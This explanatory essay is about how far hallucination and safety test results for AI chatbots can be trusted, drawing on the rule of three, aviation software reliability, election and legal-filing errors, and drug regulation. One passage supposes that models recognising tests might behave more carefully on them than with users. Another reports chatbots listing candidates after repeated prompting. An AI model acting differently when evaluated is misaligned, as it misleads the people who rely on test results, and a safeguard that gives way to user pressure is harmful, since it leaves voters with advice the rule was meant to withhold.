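Carbon's two published rates almost certainly come from different effort settings. The 11% is for high effort. In November, Voss (2026) reported 4.2% on version 1.1 in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* without giving an effort setting, but Artificial Analysis' page lists 4% for Carbon at medium effort. If both figures come from the same version of the test, more reasoning made Carbon more likely to give wrong answers.

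Voss's article also describes the model as hallucinating "4.2% of the time", which misreads the definition. Since Carbon answered at least 45% of the questions correctly, it gave wrong answers to at most about 2.3% of all questions.

Developers also test at different levels of reasoning effort. According to its *GPT-5.6 August Updates*, OpenAI runs safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting available to users, because most use is at such settings, and capability tests at the maximum. A developer's low-effort rate and a maximum-effort rate from Artificial Analysis may therefore describe the same model under quite different conditions.

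### Two announcements from OpenAI

In October 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra, an inexpensive model for everyday tasks, which its *Introducing GPT-6.1 Terra* describes as a significant step up in factuality. The Peruvian news site Crónica Viva's *OpenAI presenta GPT-6.1 Terra, con mejor comprensión visual y menos errores factuales* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's internal test at low reasoning effort, the error rate fell from 53.6% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 16.7% for the new model.

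That test was probably the one on conversations with reported errors. It is the only test listed under hallucinations in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the new Terra, and choosing conversations for earlier mistakes would explain the older model's high rate. If so, the share of responses with at least one factual error fell by about two thirds on unusually difficult material. The rates themselves, more than half for GPT-5.6 Terra and a sixth for its successor, would not apply to ordinary conversations.

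The reduction is still large, and comparing two models on the same conversations at the same effort is more informative than either rate alone. But the conversations are private, so nobody outside OpenAI can check the grading or see which kinds of error remain.

Published figures can also change after a release. According to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026), the launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, then 2% later the same day. The reported rate for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, also fell, from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimate of the performance available to users. The changes also made Astra look better relative to Sol, since its rate went from about a third of Sol's to about a fifth.

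## How much does a passed test suite prove?

OpenAI's test on reported conversations can show that a new model makes fewer errors than an old one. Showing that a model almost never makes a particular error is much harder, because it takes more prompts than most test suites contain, and the prompts have to resemble what users will ask.

### The rule of three

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to a fraction r of all prompts, and a developer tests it on n prompts picked independently and at random from ordinary use. The chance that none of them produces a harmful answer is

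(1 − r)ⁿ

The 95% upper limit is the value of r that makes this chance 5%. Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − r) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small r, ln(1 − r) is close to −r, so

r ≈ 3/n

If a test of n cases finds no failures, we can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is at most about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For example, if 1,500 people take a new painkiller and none has a bad reaction, the upper limit on the rate of bad reactions is 3/1,500, or one in 500. To show with the same confidence that a model fails less than once in 10,000 answers, a developer needs about 30,000 prompts without a failure. If one prompt fails, the developer needs about 47,000 prompts in total, and if two fail, about 63,000.

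The table applies the rule to test suites of several sizes, including SimpleQA's 4,326 questions, and then to a service that gives a billion answers.

| Prompts without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a billion answers |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10 million |
| 4,326 | 0.07% | about 690,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100,000 |
| 3 billion | 0.0000001% | 1 |

These are upper limits, and the true failure rate could be zero, but a perfect score on 4,326 questions can't rule out hundreds of thousands of failures.

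None of the models that Kalai and colleagues compared got a perfect score on SimpleQA, and o4-mini got more than three quarters of the questions wrong. The suite measures errors this common precisely enough to compare models. GPT-5-mini's error rate of 20.8%, for example, has a margin of only about 1.2 percentage points either way. But a rare fault that affects one answer in 10,000 would have about a 65% chance of not appearing in any of the 4,326 prompts, yet would appear about 100,000 times in a billion answers.

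### An old problem in aviation software

Engineers who build aircraft controls faced this difficulty decades ago, with much stricter targets. In 1993, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for about 10 billion hours, or 1.1 million years, on average before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years and produce only one failure on average, which is too few for a good estimate.

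Chatbots are easier to test in one respect, because a developer can run thousands of prompts in parallel. Butler and Finelli agree that testing becomes feasible when a system receives inputs rarely in use but can be tested quickly. By their figures, if a system received one input a day in use and each test took a tenth of a second, the million years would shrink to about 1.3 years. But they add that testers must also check whether each output is right, which often takes longer than producing it. Checking is probably the main obstacle for factual answers. If a person needed five minutes to check an answer, 30,000 answers would take 2,500 hours.

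Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, found diminishing returns from finding and fixing faults. In tests of one command and control system, the total testing time after 40 failures was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure. After 130 failures, it was 70 times. Faults that cause frequent failures show up first, and the remaining ones take longer to find because they rarely cause failures. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

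Both papers are about extreme reliability, which few people need from a chatbot. Littlewood and Strigini accept that testing can establish more modest levels. An error rate of one in 1,000 would be excellent for most questions, and 3,000 prompts answered without an error would be enough to support that figure, if the test met the formula's assumptions.

### Where real tests break the assumptions

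Test suites are seldom random samples of what people ask. Their writers prefer questions with short, checkable answers, and often choose ones that earlier models got wrong. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a program's reliability depends on the environment where people use it, and that engineers can't predict its reliability in one environment from tests in another. Testing with real users' prompts doesn't fully solve this problem, since OpenAI's simulated conversations started from such prompts and still gave inaccurate rates for many faults.

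The prompts also need to be independent, because a hundred versions of one question provide much less evidence than a hundred different questions. SimpleQA, for example, contained near-duplicates.

Test questions can also leak into the training data. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to a fifth of a suite and gets 10% of the other questions wrong. Its measured error rate will be 8%, but users will see 10%. Developers can look for leakage by comparing scores on public and private questions, unless all the questions are public. The tiny average gap on AA-Omniscience suggests that leakage has little effect on that test, though a few models may have gained more than the average.

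Grading errors matter most when the fault is rare. Suppose a model gets 1% of items wrong, and the developer's grader is as accurate as the labelling system of Obeso and colleagues, which caught 80.6% of planted errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of unchanged items. The grader would flag 0.01 × 80.6% + 0.99 × 15.8%, or about 16.4%, of the items. A developer who knows the grader's two rates can correct for them:

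true rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

This gives 1%, as it should. But if the developer believed the false-alarm rate was 14.8% instead of 15.8%, the formula would give 2.5%, more than double the correct figure. Graders that compare a short answer with a reference answer have an easier task than this one and probably make fewer mistakes, but the same arithmetic applies to them.

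Many suites run each question only once. This doesn't bias the average error rate, and for a fixed budget it is usually better to ask more questions than to repeat the same ones. But it hides which questions a model answers unreliably. The results of Kelly and colleagues showed that scores from single tries are far too optimistic for a developer who needs a model to be right every time.

Finally, a model may behave differently when the prompt looks like a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models whether each of 1,000 prompts and transcripts came from a test or from real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro, now long out of date, scored an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. The study didn't test whether the models then answered differently. Recognising a test can't supply a fact the model never learned, but a model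 might abstain more often or check its work more carefully on a test than it does with users.

### Which untested questions are like the tested ones?

A great advantage of random sampling is that it doesn't require knowing how the model works. If a developer could draw test prompts at random from next month's use, the 3/n limit would hold for that month. But the developer can only draw from past use, and people keep bringing new subjects, documents and tools. Someone then has to judge which new cases are similar enough to the tested ones for the results to apply.

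In many fields, engineers can use their knowledge of the mechanism to judge how untested cases will turn out. An engineer who has tested a steel beam under two loads can calculate how it will bend under a load in between. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software lacks this continuity, because a small change in the input can produce a completely different output. Programmers can partly make up for this by reading the code. If a ticketing program charges a lower fare from the age of 65, tests at 64, 65 and 80 cover most of what could go wrong, because the code treats everyone aged 65 or over the same way.

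Nobody can yet sort a language model's inputs like this, and a model may process questions differently even when they look alike to a person. Faghih and colleagues found that paraphrases can change a model's answer. A model can also use the same feature for tasks that look unrelated, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when adding numbers and dating journal volumes. A developer who retrained that model to add more accurately would have had no obvious reason to retest its citations.

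Not knowing how a model works is therefore most harmful when developers try to apply test results to cases they didn't sample. Knowing which questions share a mechanism would help them choose what to test, even if it couldn't explain individual errors. This may be a more realistic use for interpretability than tracing every wrong answer to its cause.

### Errors that reach users

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, NPR reported that chatbots were getting facts about voting wrong (McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*). The consulting firm Dewey Square Group put real voters' questions to seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, and Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises the results. In October, 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics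 were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. On voting questions, Claude gave wrong or outdated information about one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten.

Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because the researchers did part of the work through its programming interface. The nonprofit said it had checked answers from that interface against those from the website and found them comparable. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections. OpenAI objected that "the experiment described" did not represent how most voters use ChatGPT, but this seems to refer to a separate test that NPR ran.

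In that test, NPR asked five chatbots which candidates to vote for in New York races. All five declined at first, but four produced lists of candidates after two or three prompts, which often included a claim that the user was in a hurry. A test with only one prompt per chatbot would have recorded five passes. Abdiaziz Ahmed of the Brennan Center, a policy institute, told NPR that a rule against recommending candidates "has to work every time."

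Other studies report even higher rates, but they count different things. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) describes a study from September in which nearly a third of answers about voting were incomplete or outdated, though an incomplete answer may contain nothing false. States United's *AI and Elections* cites a study that The New York Times commissioned in early 2026, on general questions rather than elections. Depending on the model, 37% to 56% of the answers in Google's AI Overviews made claims that the cited sources did not support, but those claims could still have been true.

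Damien Charlotin, a French legal researcher, keeps a database of court decisions in which a party relied on material that AI had invented. It had 2,334 cases from around the world by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, found that 1,492 of the 2,184 cases listed on 10 October were from the United States. Of the US cases, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers.

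*Mata v. Avianca*, from 2023, is one of the best-known court cases involving AI hallucinations. Charlotin recounts in *AI Hallucination Cases* that two lawyers who had used ChatGPT cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the court questioned them, they submitted supposed copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also invented. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at about 712 in late December 2025, and it has grown quickly since. But the quarterly figures for 2026 have fallen, from 462 to 435 to 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools for the decline, and he doesn't consider hallucinations a major problem in the courts.

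Charlotin may be right about the trend, but part of the fall could disappear as he finds more cases. The quarterly figures add up to 1,390. If they cover the whole database, 944 of those cases date from before 2026. The count in late December was about 712, so he must have added more than 200 older cases after the year ended. The counts for recent quarters will probably rise in the same way. A court decision can also come months after the filing, so some of the 2026 cases may involve models from 2025.

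The database can't provide an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings relied on AI or how many invented citations went unnoticed. It also gives developers little information, since by Vaquill's count only 117 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers name a tool. About 57 of these mention ChatGPT or a GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 name a product sold specifically to lawyers.

Yin found that journals and preprint moderators caught only a fraction of the invented references in scientific papers. These references also gave disproportionate credit to male and already prominent scholars, so the errors would not average out.

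### The comparison with medicines

One argument for relying on tests is that medicine does too. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before the pharmacologist John Vane showed in 1971 how it works. Regulators approve a medicine when trials show that its benefits outweigh its harms, even if nobody fully understands how it works. A plausible mechanism can't replace a trial, because many drugs that ought to work don't. Research on language models has run into the same problem, as when the H-Neurons predicted false answers but switching them off didn't make models more accurate.

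The rule of three also applies to drug trials, which are too small to reveal rare harms reliably, so regulators keep collecting reports after approval. Developers can similarly release a model to a few users first and watch for problems. Suppose 1% of users get a new model and receive ten million answers from it in a week. A fault that affects one answer in 10,000 would occur about 1,000 times, although a suite of 4,326 prompts would probably have missed it.

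The developer might not notice those cases. If users reported 1% of them, the developer would receive about ten reports among all the other complaints. People often ask a chatbot because they don't know the answer, so it is hard for them to recognise a false one. When Anthropic's servers degraded Claude's answers in 2025, users did complain, but their reports did not point to a single cause.

The comparison holds less well over time, because a drug stays the same. Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in 2004, after five years on the market, when a long trial showed that it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes. That evidence applied to every pill of Vioxx sold. By contrast, OpenAI published its system card for GPT-5.6 about two months before the one for GPT-6 Astra, and by November it had GPT-6.2 Astra. By the time a five-year study of any of these models finished, its results would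 apply mainly to a model that had already been replaced.

Some of the evidence about an old model carries over to its successor, especially if the developer trained both in similar ways, but it is hard to know how much. Littlewood and Strigini raise the same problem for software repairs, which change far less than training a new model does. A repair can introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much harm a bad repair can do. The only way they see to gain confidence in the repaired program is to run it for a long time without a failure resulting from the repair.

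Regulators let manufacturers update flu vaccines every year without repeating the large trials, because the manufacturing process stays the same, only the strains change, and scientists know a good deal about how the vaccine protects people. Skipping the trials depends on understanding what has changed and what has not, and developers have no comparable knowledge of how one language model differs from the next.

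Regulators also approve a drug for particular conditions, whereas people use a general assistant for almost anything. The comparison works best when an organisation tests one version of a model for one job. In the prescription study by Liu, Ding and colleagues, for example, the model with the leaflets missed none of the 62 faulty prescriptions, so by the rule of three the upper limit on its miss rate is about 3/62, or just under 5%. That limit would be too high for a flight computer, but the junior pharmacists working alone missed 28. Showing that a tool improves on fallible people takes far less evidence than showing that it almost never fails. Littlewood and Strigini make a similar point about robotic surgery, where even a moderately dependable machine could reduce the risk if it replaced work in which people often make mistakes.

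The 5% limit applies only to that model, used with those leaflets and similar prescriptions. A hospital could keep the evidence valid by using the same version for years, but it would miss the improvements in newer models. If it upgraded, it would have to run the test again.
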